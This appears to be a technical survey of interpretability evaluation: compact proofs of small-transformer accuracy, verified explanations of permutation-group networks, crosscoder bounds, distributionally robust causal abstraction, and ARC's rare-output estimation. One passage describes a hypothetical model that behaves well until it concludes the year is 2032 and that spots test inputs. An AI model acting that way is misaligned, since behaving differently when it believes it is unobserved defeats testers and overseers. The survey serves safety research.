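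More varied examples can expose errors that resampling misses. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the model's training data. To check this, they retrained the scene classifier's last layer on each probing dataset to imitate the original model's predictions. The retrained model matched the original 76% of the time on ADE20k and 64% on Pascal, so neither dataset was a close substitute for the training data. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead recommend testing a label on several datasets. This would be the better test for a label meant to hold wherever the model is used, since resampling the Quora questions would never have shown that neuron 221 also responds to historical events.

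## Proofs of accuracy built from an understanding of small transformers

Testing an explanation on varied examples can show that it is wrong but can't prove that it is right. A more direct test is to use the explanation in a proof. If researchers know how a model works, they should be able to prove, without running it on every input, that it usually gives the right answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues tried this with transformers small enough that they could also run every input and compare the accuracy they had proved with the actual accuracy.

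### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models have a single attention head and no multilayer perceptrons. Each was trained on less than 2.5% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. On average, they answered 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

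An attention head gives each number in the sequence a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the four positions in proportion to those weights. In these models, the score depends almost entirely on the number's size. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 30, 50, 20, practically all the weight goes to 50. The head then copies the number it attends to by raising that number's output score.

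The order of the numbers barely matters. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy was 99.93%. The last number in the sequence also affects the output without passing through the head, but this *direct path* contributes little.

This account has a small flaw, because copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. The flaw hardly affects accuracy, since only about one sequence in 7,000 contains only such numbers.

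### What the theorem says

Every theorem in the paper has the same form. If $U$ is the uniform distribution over sequences and $M(x)$ is the model's top answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim U}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(x)=\max(x)\}\big]\ \ge\ b.$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the left side is the model's average accuracy. Since the explanation always predicts the largest number, this is also the average agreement between the model and the explanation.

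A proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The second is a record of running that calculation on one model's weights to get the number $b$. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Apart from rounding errors, which they leave to future work, $b$ is certain to be a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

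However, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of 90% could still be wrong every time the two largest different values are neighbours, such as 41 and 42, because such sequences make up only 6.1% of the total. The bound offers some protection if the mix of inputs changes. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the error rate is at most 4.7%, and it stays at or below 9.4% if no sequence becomes more than twice as likely. Gross and colleagues add that their calculations treat groups of sequences separately, so a researcher can reweight the groups to get a bound for another distribution.

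Sampling works better for someone who only wants to know the average accuracy. If a model gets 9,992 of 10,000 random sequences right, Hoeffding's inequality shows that its accuracy is at least 97.3%, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. That bound is higher than any from the paper's shortened proofs. The proofs are mainly useful for testing the explanation.

### Assuming the worst about what is left over

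The proofs rely on *pessimal ablation*, which gives the unexplained parts of the model whichever of their possible values hurt its performance most. If the model is still right with these values, it must also be right with the real ones. Ordinary patching can't prove this, because the real values could hurt performance more than the zero or average it substitutes.

Pessimism also makes proofs shorter. Suppose the largest number is 50, and copying puts its output score at least 7 points above every other number's. The direct path can reduce this lead by an amount that depends on the last number in the sequence. An exact check would cover every combination of largest and last number. A pessimistic check finds the biggest reduction that any last number can cause and subtracts it in every case. If that reduction is 2 points, the score for 50 stays at least 5 points ahead, whatever the last number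 is.

However, a proof may count some correct answers as wrong. If the lead were only 1 point, the pessimistic check would reject every sequence whose largest number is 50, even though the model might answer correctly for most last numbers.

A researcher needs to understand the model to know where a proof can assume the worst case without weakening the bound much. Assuming the worst about the direct path lowers the bound only a little, because that path has small effects. Assuming the worst about the attention weights, with no restriction on them, would give an accuracy bound of 0%, since a model that puts no attention on the largest number can't output it.

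### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion, and uses no understanding of how the model works.

Knowing how the head works allows a much shorter proof. The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 30 does no more damage than the worse of the two would do alone. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this for their architecture. They can then show that the model is right on 12, 30, 50, 20 by checking simpler sequences such as 12, 12, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. The proof also assumes the least favourable order. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. This *cubic* proof takes about four million times fewer operations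 than running every sequence, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

A shorter proof treats all numbers well below the largest as interchangeable and assumes the worst one is present. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, copying usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points. With the head's full attention, a wrong number could typically move some rival answer's score by about 43 points. A number 1 below the largest gets about a third as much weight, so its effect is about 13 points, enough to overturn the lead. A number 3 below has an effect of about 1 point. Which wrong numbers appear therefore matters much only for those close to the largest.

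The table shows how the average bound changes as the proofs simplify more of the model.

| What the proof does | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every sequence | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Checks sequences with at most three different values | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Groups the numbers well below the largest | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also reduces the attention scores to their main pattern | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ |
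| Also simplifies the direct path in this way | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ |
| Uses the cheapest error bounds for attention and the direct path | 28.3% | $2^{21}$ |

Accepting the fall from 70.2% to 28.3% did not meaningfully reduce the computation at this size, but it lets parts of the calculation grow more slowly as the vocabulary and the model get larger.

The cubic proof already scales well to longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer sequences. For sequences of 20 numbers, running a model on every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the number used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

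### The mean-plus-difference trick

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the mathematics rather than the model. For example, a proof that takes little compute handles two variables at a time, even when a quantity depends on three.

Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts. Both depend on the largest number, which is either A or B. The first part also depends on the last number, and the second part also depends on a third number.

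| Largest number | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 |
| B | 0 or 1 | 10 or 11 |

The lead is always at least 10. But a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets 0 for both, so it guarantees nothing. The two zeros never occur together, because the first occurs only with B and the second only with A.

The proof splits the second part into its average and its deviation from that average. The average is 0.5 for A and 10.5 for B. Adding it to the first part gives at least $10+0.5$ for A and $0+10.5$ for B, so the worst case is 10.5. The deviation is never below −0.5, so the total is at least 10. This bound is the exact minimum in this example, and deriving it doesn't require considering all three variables together.

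The trick works when the second part varies a lot with the largest number and only slightly with the third. Researchers who have studied the model know where this is true. Without the trick, the proof in the table that guarantees 70.2% accuracy would guarantee only 34.9%, with about the same number of operations.

### How proof length relates to understanding

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting the unexplained numbers it still has to take from the model. A proof that runs the model on every sequence treats it as a table with 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers ($2^{30}$). The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$ numbers unexplained, and the shorter ones leave $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$.

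By this measure, proofs that use more understanding tend to have worse bounds, but the comparison mixes proofs of very different lengths. Shorter proofs discard more detail, some of which affects the answer. Among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. For example, some proofs reduce the attention scores to a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. Models whose scores were closer to that pattern had higher bounds, and for one type of proof this accounted for about 41% of the variation between models.

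### Why small errors add up in a proof

If ten parts of a model each have an error of at most 0.1, a proof that uses no other information has to allow for a total error of 1.0. The total reaches 1.0 only if all ten errors are 0.1 in size and have the same sign. If their signs are instead random and independent, the total is typically about $0.1\times\sqrt{10}$, or 0.3. With 10,000 such errors, the worst case is 1,000 and the typical total is about 10.

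Attention scores, which a model computes by multiplying four matrices, are a real example. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and asked how much the leftovers could change the difference between two scores. In the model they examined, the leftovers could actually change it by at most 1.85. Scores on this scale rise by about 7 from one number to the next, so the leftovers are harmless.

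However, finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. The best bound found without multiplying all four was 5.67. A method that needs less computation, growing only in proportion to the number of weights, gave 97. An error of that size could in theory make the head score 37 above 50. Another standard method gave 2,732, which is more than the difference between the scores of 0 and 63. Looser bounds lead to weaker accuracy guarantees. Proofs using the method that gave 5.67 guarantee about two-thirds accuracy, and proofs using the method that gave 97 guarantee about 30%.

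Depth makes the problem worse because each layer can amplify the errors it receives. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes the bound as

$$\varepsilon_l\ \le\ K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau_l,$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ is the error after layer $l$, $\tau_l$ is the new error from that layer, and $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. If the output scores differ by only a few points, both bounds are vacuous.

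Meanwhile, the measured error can stay small. It would reach the bound only if, at every layer, it pointed in the direction that the layer stretches most, and errors that resemble random noise seldom do. But a proof has to show why they don't in this particular model. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason that a person could understand. The only available argument may be the full calculation, with every weight multiplied out. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross calls unstructured noise the remaining bottleneck for the approach.

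### Competing explanations of networks that combine rearrangements

Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied networks that learn to combine the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Each network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. It has one hidden layer and no attention.

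Researchers had already published two different explanations. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) noticed that each neuron's weights come from a single *representation*, a way of writing every rearrangement as a matrix. They concluded that the network multiplies matrices, but did not explain how the neurons do this. Stander and colleagues (2024) instead linked each neuron to a set of possible answers, such as all the rearrangements that move object 2 to place 4. The neuron's inputs cancel when the right answer is in the set, and otherwise the neuron favours answers outside it.

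Wu and colleagues tried to turn the second explanation into a proof. The explanation does not specify how strongly a neuron responds when the right answer is outside its set, or how much it then favours each of the other answers, so a proof has to assume the worst case for both. The resulting lower bound on accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks they trained, although the networks were almost perfectly accurate.

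Their own explanation includes more of the structure. They found that a typical group of neurons corresponds to five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and that each rearrangement moves these points into one another's places. The group has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. When the neurons are all present and properly coordinated, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it differs from the right one. An idealised network of this kind behaves the same way on all 14,400 inputs, so checking it on one input is enough.

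The proof then compares the real network with the idealised one. It calculates the right answer's smallest lead in the idealised network and the most that the real network's scores could reduce that lead. If the lead is larger than the reduction, the real network must be right too.

This method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The average bound was only 50.4%, because most of the other networks had a bound of 0%. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. That saving is too small to be useful, so the bounds matter here only as evidence about the explanations.

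Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from their explanation in one of two ways. In some, the neurons did not share a direction, as the explanation requires. These networks also had larger weights and a higher training loss, so training had probably settled on a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The average bound for the remaining 55% was 91.7%.

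All the networks had the properties that the two earlier explanations described, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the difference. A more common test, altering parts of a network and observing the effects, did not reveal it either. Stander and colleagues had used this test to support their explanation, but when Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that the explanation could not fit, the results went in the same direction.

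The new explanation also shows why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. The more common one needs only 25 neurons for a complete set of pairs because its smallest set of points has five members, while the other needs 100 because its smallest set has ten.

### Attempts on language models

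Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to generate them automatically. A *crosscoder* is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared dictionary of features. In principle, a general procedure could apply the layer-by-layer formula above to turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model.

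In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, this approach gives meaningful bounds for a single multilayer perceptron but vacuous ones for the whole model. Part of the error comes from interactions between features. The simplest version of the proof assumes that one feature dominates each neuron on each input, and bounds the effect of the rest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total input from features.

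Training can make the assumption more accurate. Adding a penalty on interactions raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 92% when the researchers let the reconstruction error grow by a quarter. In one test, when they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in the middle layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. But the full proof would also need tight bounds for attention and for the steps that rescale activations between layers, and these are still missing.

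In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a bound on the largest difference between a GPT-2 layer's real values and those of an interpretable stand-in. The bound holds at every point in a region around the activations of a sentence and its altered versions, so it is a worst-case guarantee for that region.

At layer 1, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction was typically within 1 of the real value in every coordinate. That is not especially close, since the altered sentences shifted the model's own activations by similar amounts. Reconstructions were worse in later layers. Loose proofs are not the whole explanation, since the largest errors that Ladner and Althoff found with adversarial searches also grew with depth.

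Retraining helped here too. Training the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bound as part of the objective reduced the certified error by about 90%, and the autoencoder used fewer features. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the strongest throughout the region. The model's sensitivity to small changes may be part of the reason, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

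Each of these guarantees applies to a single layer and assumes a given region of activations at that layer. To cover the whole model, every output a layer can produce from its region has to fall inside the next layer's region. At layer 6, the region was about five times too small for this. Passing a single region through the whole model avoids the mismatch, but the region often becomes too large for the bounds to be informative.

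### Grading explanations by their bounds

According to the Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on this research, researchers want a numerical grade for understanding mainly so that they can optimise for it and perhaps trust explanations that an automated system finds. A proof suits this purpose because a false explanation cannot raise the bound above the model's true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* adds that the method rewards simplicity as well as accuracy. Simplicity matters because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without explaining how the model works.

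A good bound from a short proof is therefore strong evidence that an explanation is right about what matters for accuracy. A poor bound is much harder to interpret. It may mean that the explanation is wrong, as it did for many of the networks that combine rearrangements. It may also mean that the proof is clumsy, since the mean-plus-difference trick doubled a bound without any change to the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own comparison, saying that the earlier explanation does capture something real and that their proof may have given it a worse bound than necessary.

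The objection about harmless noise goes further, because a better proof might not exist. Gross and colleagues reply that poor bounds suggest gaps in understanding, and that difficulties with proofs are difficulties with understanding networks. This reply is persuasive if the unexplained part of the model has structure that nobody has found yet, but less so if that part is true noise. In that case, someone could know everything worth knowing about the model and still be unable to write a short proof, so their explanation would get a low grade for reasons unrelated to its quality.

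The leftovers in the attention scores were not quite noise, however. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values of similar size, the largest effect on a score difference was about 1.31, roughly four standard deviations below the true figure of 1.85. They suggest that training allowed bigger errors for bigger numbers because a large maximum is usually further from the runner-up. Assuming pure noise would have underestimated the error by a small amount, while the worst-case bound that took little compute, 97, was about 50 times too high.

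A poor bound is easier to interpret alongside an estimate of the true error, which Ladner and Althoff get from adversarial search. If the search finds an error close to the bound, the bound is poor because the explanation is inaccurate. If the two are far apart, researchers can learn little about the explanation from the bound, and they can look for a tighter proof or give up certainty and use a heuristic estimate.

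## A causal abstraction trained against a ball of distributions

A bound on accuracy concerns a model's outputs, while *causal abstraction* is a way to make claims about the steps that produce them. It involves checking whether a detailed causal description of a system and a simpler one predict the same result when someone interferes with the system.

Suppose smoking leaves tar in the lungs, and tar raises the risk of cancer. In the detailed version, tar is 2 times smoking plus some noise, and risk is 3 times tar. The simple version has only two variables, smoking and risk, and sets risk to 6 times smoking. If we set smoking to 1 in the detailed version, tar averages 2 and risk averages 6, and we can then drop tar to get a simplified result. If we simplify first and then set smoking to 1, risk is also 6. The simple version is an abstraction of the detailed one if the order of simplifying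 and intervening doesn't matter for any intervention on a stated list. The list is necessary because the simple version has no variable for tar, so it can't predict what would happen if someone cleaned the tar out of the lungs.

For a neural network, the detailed version is the network and the simple version is a proposed algorithm. Geiger and colleagues use the example of a network that takes four shapes as input and answers "yes" if the first pair and the last pair both match, or if neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. Given two squares followed by a square and a triangle, the answer is "no". A researcher takes the activations that supposedly record whether the first pair matches and replaces them with activations from an input whose first pair doesn't match. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should switch to "yes". *Interchange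 intervention accuracy* is the share of such replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and $81^3$ (531,441) ways to combine an original input with replacements for both pairs, so their code could check every case. For larger networks, researchers usually measure the accuracy on a sample, so it is another form of average agreement.

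In their general definition, Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose how to measure each error, how to weight the interventions and which statistic to report. The statistic can matter a lot. In one of their examples, the detailed version adds two whole numbers and the simple version adds only multiples of 10. For 17 and 25, adding and then rounding down gives 40, but rounding down first gives 30. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add to 10 or more, which happens for 45% of pairs. The average error is therefore 4.5, and the maximum is 10. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had earlier proposed using the maximum.

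### One environment, some or all

The smoking example works only if the noise in tar averages zero. In a city where polluted air adds 1 unit of tar, setting smoking to 1 gives an average risk of 9, but the simple version still predicts 6. An *environment* is a distribution of such outside influences.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) ranks claims by the environments they cover. The weakest kind requires consistency in one environment, and the strongest in all of them. Learning the strongest kind of abstraction is infeasible because it would take data from infinitely many environments. The paper's method, DIROCA, aims for consistency across a chosen set of environments, using data from a single environment for each version.

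The set is a ball around the observed environment. It contains every distribution within a given *Wasserstein distance*, which is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability:

$$W_2(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\pi}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\|X-Y\|^2}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan for how much probability to move from each starting point $X$ to each end point $Y$. Adding 1 unit of tar to everyone is a root-mean-square shift of 1. Adding 10 units to 1% of people is also a shift of 1, because $\sqrt{0.01\times 10^2}=1$. A ball of radius 1 therefore contains both changes. It can also include values that nobody has observed, which a cap on how much more likely an input can become would exclude.

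DIROCA looks for a matrix $T$ that converts the detailed variables into the simple ones:

$$\min_{T}\ \sup_{\rho\in\mathbb{B}_\epsilon(\hat\rho)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\iota\sim q}\big[e_T(\rho,\iota)\big].$$

The error $e_T(\rho,\iota)$ measures how much the result of applying intervention $\iota$ in environment $\rho$ differs depending on whether we intervene or simplify first. The ball $\mathbb{B}_\epsilon(\hat\rho)$ of radius $\epsilon$ is centred on the observed environment $\hat\rho$, and the interventions are weighted by $q$. Training alternates between shifting the noise within the ball to increase the error and adjusting $T$ to reduce it.

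The objective takes the worst case over environments but only the average over interventions, a choice Felekis and colleagues made to keep the computation practical. One of their simulations has 21 interventions, so the score could be low even if the abstraction failed seriously on one of them.

The ball also lets the environments of the two versions change independently. Tar could rise in the detailed version while risk falls in the simple one, even though both describe the same people. No matrix can be exactly consistent across such a set, because one detailed environment would have to match several different simple ones. Earlier theory avoided this by assuming that each detailed environment is paired with one simple environment, but Felekis and colleagues consider that assumption too strong.

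They also prove a bound on the worst-case error. For a single intervention, let $a$ be the root-mean-square error on the observed data, and let $\epsilon_\ell$ and $\epsilon_h$ be the radii for the detailed and simple versions. After any shift that the training considers, the root-mean-square error is at most

$$a+\epsilon_h+\epsilon_\ell\|T\|,$$

where $\|T\|$ is the most that $T$ can stretch a vector. If $a$ is 0.5, both radii are 0.1 and $\|T\|$ is 2, the bound is 0.8. It holds for any matrix, including one trained without robustness.

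However, the general form of the method adds a shift to one variable without passing it on to that variable's effects. It would treat polluted air as raising tar by 1 and leaving risk unchanged, when risk should rise by 3. The versions of DIROCA for linear causal models use matrices that carry each shift through to the shifted variable's effects.

### Choosing the radius

A larger ball protects against more shifts but may give a worse abstraction for the observed environment. Felekis and colleagues prove a theorem that links the radius to the amount of data. It assumes independent samples and an environment in which extreme values are very rare. For an environment with $d$ variables, where $d$ is more than 2, and a large enough number of samples $N$, the radius is

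$$\epsilon=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The true environment then lies inside the ball with probability at least $1-\eta$. If each version's radius has a 5% chance of being too small, both radii are large enough with probability at least 90%.

This radius shrinks slowly as data is added when there are many variables. Halving it takes 8 times as much data with three variables, 64 times as much with six, and $2^{3072}$ times as much with the 3,072 colour values in a small image.

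The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the unknown environment, and the theorem proves only that they exist. Felekis and colleagues set them by hand, with $c_2$ at 1 and $c_1$ between 1 and 1,000, so the stated probability is not guaranteed in their experiments. With these settings, the theorem gives a radius of at most about 3.1 at any sample size. They list a radius of 61.69 for one image dataset, which must involve some other scaling.

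Even with the right constants, the theorem covers only *sampling error*, the difference between a finite sample and the environment it came from. Collecting 100 times as many records from one hospital shrinks the radius, but it doesn't make the next hospital any more similar to the first. With unlimited data the radius would fall to zero, and the method would offer no protection against change. Choosing a radius that covers future change requires evidence about how much environments differ, which more data from a single environment can't provide.

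### What robustness gained and cost

Felekis and colleagues tested DIROCA on three lung-cancer simulations, data from battery manufacturing, and images of coloured digits. The table shows the average error on clean data and on data with strong noise added to the variables. The version without robustness is DIROCA with a radius of zero. The scales differ between rows.

| Test | No robustness | Theorem's radius | Best radius tried |
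|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, three variables | 1.25 → 6.74 | 2.67 → 11.28 | 1.74 → 2.37 |
| Lung cancer, linear | 5.45 → 64.73 | 5.86 → 61.86 | 6.81 → 22.99 |
| Lung cancer, non-linear | 16.4 → 877 | 16.0 → 808 | 9.0 → 122 |
| Batteries | 94 → 320 | 84 → 297 | 78 → 268 |
| Coloured digits | 88% → 22,207% | 70% → 215% | 20% → 48% |

With the radius that performed best in each test, DIROCA had a much lower error under noise in every test except the battery one, where the results varied so much between runs that the improvement is hard to judge. But someone preparing for an unknown shift couldn't choose the radius this way, because they wouldn't have the test results.

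The theorem's radius usually helped much less, and in the smoking test it made the error under noise worse. It also did worse in versions of the two linear simulations that didn't assume bell-shaped noise, with errors of 674 against 393 and 2,928 against 1,291. These results don't mean the theorem failed, since the radius in the smoking test was 0.11 and the added noise had a standard deviation of 5, so the noisy data were probably far outside the ball. On the digits, the theorem's radius greatly reduced the relative error, but only to 215%, which is worse than the 100% that a matrix that always gave zero would have.

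On clean data, robust training raised the error in the smoking test from 1.25 to between 1.74 and 2.67, and the smallest radius gave the highest error. Felekis and colleagues attribute the increase to robust training being conservative, but that effect should grow with the radius. A ball of radius 0.11 should hardly change the best matrix, so part of the increase probably comes from the training procedure. In the linear lung-cancer simulation, robust training with a radius of 2 barely raised the error on clean data (from 5.45 to 5.53) and cut the error under noise by 60%.

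In the non-linear simulation, robust training helped even without a shift. Training reuses one set of noise samples for every intervention, and the non-robust version overfit them. Its error was 2.42 on the training noise and 16.39 on fresh noise. Robust training with a radius of 4 gave errors of 13.48 and 8.98. An ordinary penalty on large entries in $T$ might prevent overfitting just as well, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

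Felekis and colleagues also report that DIROCA tolerates mistakes in the mapping from detailed interventions to simple ones. The evidence for this is mixed. In the linear lung-cancer simulation with non-Gaussian noise, the best robust version had an error of 304.1, compared with 305.5 for the non-robust version. In the smoking test with Gaussian noise, the non-robust version had the lower error, 0.71 compared with 1.43 for the best robust version.

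### How far this is from a large network

The simulations have three or six detailed variables, and Felekis and colleagues trained everything on a laptop. The largest test maps 3,072 colour values to the 64 numbers that an image encoder produces, but it doesn't examine how the encoder computes them. None of the experiments tests an explanation of a network's internal mechanism.

DIROCA also assumes that each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. A trained network normally computes its activations without noise, so the randomness comes from its inputs, and the words in a text are far from independent. Applying the method to a language model would therefore require a different description of the environment. The method also requires a known detailed causal graph, a known simple one, and a known match between interventions on the two. The network's wiring provides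 the detailed graph, but the researcher still has to propose the rest.

The remaining restriction is that $T$ must be linear, meaning that each simple variable is a weighted sum of detailed ones. Felekis and colleagues hope to remove this restriction. Geiger and colleagues also want a theory that allows non-linear maps, since a network may store information in ways that no weighted sum can recover. For claims about mechanisms, though, the restriction may prevent empty results.

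### Perfect agreement with the wrong algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that sufficiently flexible maps can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task. They assume that the network solves the task, gives different activations for different inputs at every layer, and can reach every output from every layer. They also assume that it has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's steps, and that the inputs are countable, as texts are.

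If every input leaves a unique trace in the activations, a flexible map can use that trace to identify the input. It can then compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention and set the activations so that the network gives the same output. The network and the algorithm then agree perfectly under every intervention that replaces values with ones from other inputs. A worst-case guarantee of zero error would therefore hold for many incompatible algorithms, and proving it would not show which of them the network uses.

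Sutter and colleagues show that training can find such maps in practice. They tried to match Pythia language models on the name task to an algorithm that checks which of the two names appears again before the blank. A non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. It could also match the algorithm to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, neither of which can do the task. With the most flexible map, the algorithm and the 410-million-parameter model agreed nearly perfectly from the start of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

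Flexible maps did not always succeed. In the task with two pairs, one proposed algorithm copies the first item before computing the answer. Agreement with this algorithm stayed near 50% for every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was not flexible enough, since the network seems to store the first item.

The maps for the name task also failed on names absent from the training data. This suggests that testing on shifted data can expose some false matches, because a map that has memorised particular names will fail on new ones. Such tests can't rule out every false match, since by the theorem a perfect map exists for the whole set of inputs, even if training on limited data is unlikely to find it.

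Restricting the map to linear functions is a more direct defence. In the 410-million-parameter model, agreement under a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the task, as expected if the map reflects a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. Agreement also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the linear map may have learned part of the task itself.

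Whether the restriction is right depends on how networks store information. Small networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there is no known case of a non-linear representation playing the role of an algorithm's variable in a pretrained large language model. It adds that some researchers consider linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive, and that the dispute is partly about which operations on a network should count as evidence.

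Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Their experiments also suggest repeating the search on a copy of the network with random weights as a control. If the agreement is as high as in the trained network, it comes from the map and is not evidence of anything the network learned.

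## Estimating failures too rare to sample

A bound on an abstraction's error doesn't help much in estimating how often a model will do something disastrous. The usual way to estimate that rate is to run the model on random inputs and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So $n$ tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$, but they don't support a much lower bound. After a million such tests, the bound is about 3 in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

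*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives two reasons to care about rates this low. People may run a model far more often after its release than developers did in training, and a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might spot inconsistencies and realise it was being tested. If they randomised details such as the president's name, a tiny share of the possible articles might be convincing. The testers would probably never draw one of these, so they would need to estimate the failure rate without seeing a failure.

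Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is trying to make such estimates by analysing a model's internals.

### Independence as the default

A proof has to cover the worst way the unexplained parts of a model could interact, so its bounds loosen as errors compound. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes keeping the mechanistic argument but dropping the requirement to cover the worst case. The resulting argument, which ARC calls a *heuristic explanation*, treats the unexplained parts as unrelated by default and gives a best guess that anyone can revise by pointing out a connection.

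People already reason this way about the digits of π. They expect about a tenth of them to be 0 because they know of no reason for one digit to appear more often than another, and they would change their minds if someone found a pattern. Interpretability researchers do the same. Suppose one neuron in an image model detects curves crudely and passes its signal to a later neuron that detects them better. Until somebody finds another neuron that cancels the signal, researchers giving a heuristic explanation assume there isn't one, whereas in a proof they would have to rule it out.

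ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

Without a guaranteed bound, ARC needs another way to grade explanations. It proposes measuring two kinds of surprise in bits and adding them up. The first is how many arbitrary-looking facts the explanation relies on, and the second is how unlikely the behaviour still is once you accept those facts. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as the result of a coin flip, or 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit to the explanation. An OR gate gives TRUE three-quarters of the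 time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is $256\log_2(1/0.75)\approx 106$ bits, and the total falls to 107. It takes 23 bits to describe how the gates in one half of the circuit mirror those in the other, which makes one half always output the opposite of the other. The circuit must then output TRUE, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

### Rare outputs of small language models

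Wu and Hilton turned the idea into a measurable task, using transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. As a harmless stand-in for failure, they used the event of a chosen token getting the model's highest score. For each kind of input, they selected up to 256 tokens whose chances of getting the highest score were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs.

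Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token. They draw inputs from a distribution $Q$ that favours the token, then correct for having done so:

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{token}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{token on }x\}\right].$$

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ that makes failures more common, then weights each failure to correct for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under $Q$ as under the original distribution $P$, a failure on that input counts for a thousandth. One version of the method adjusts the probability of each input token separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that together cause failures.

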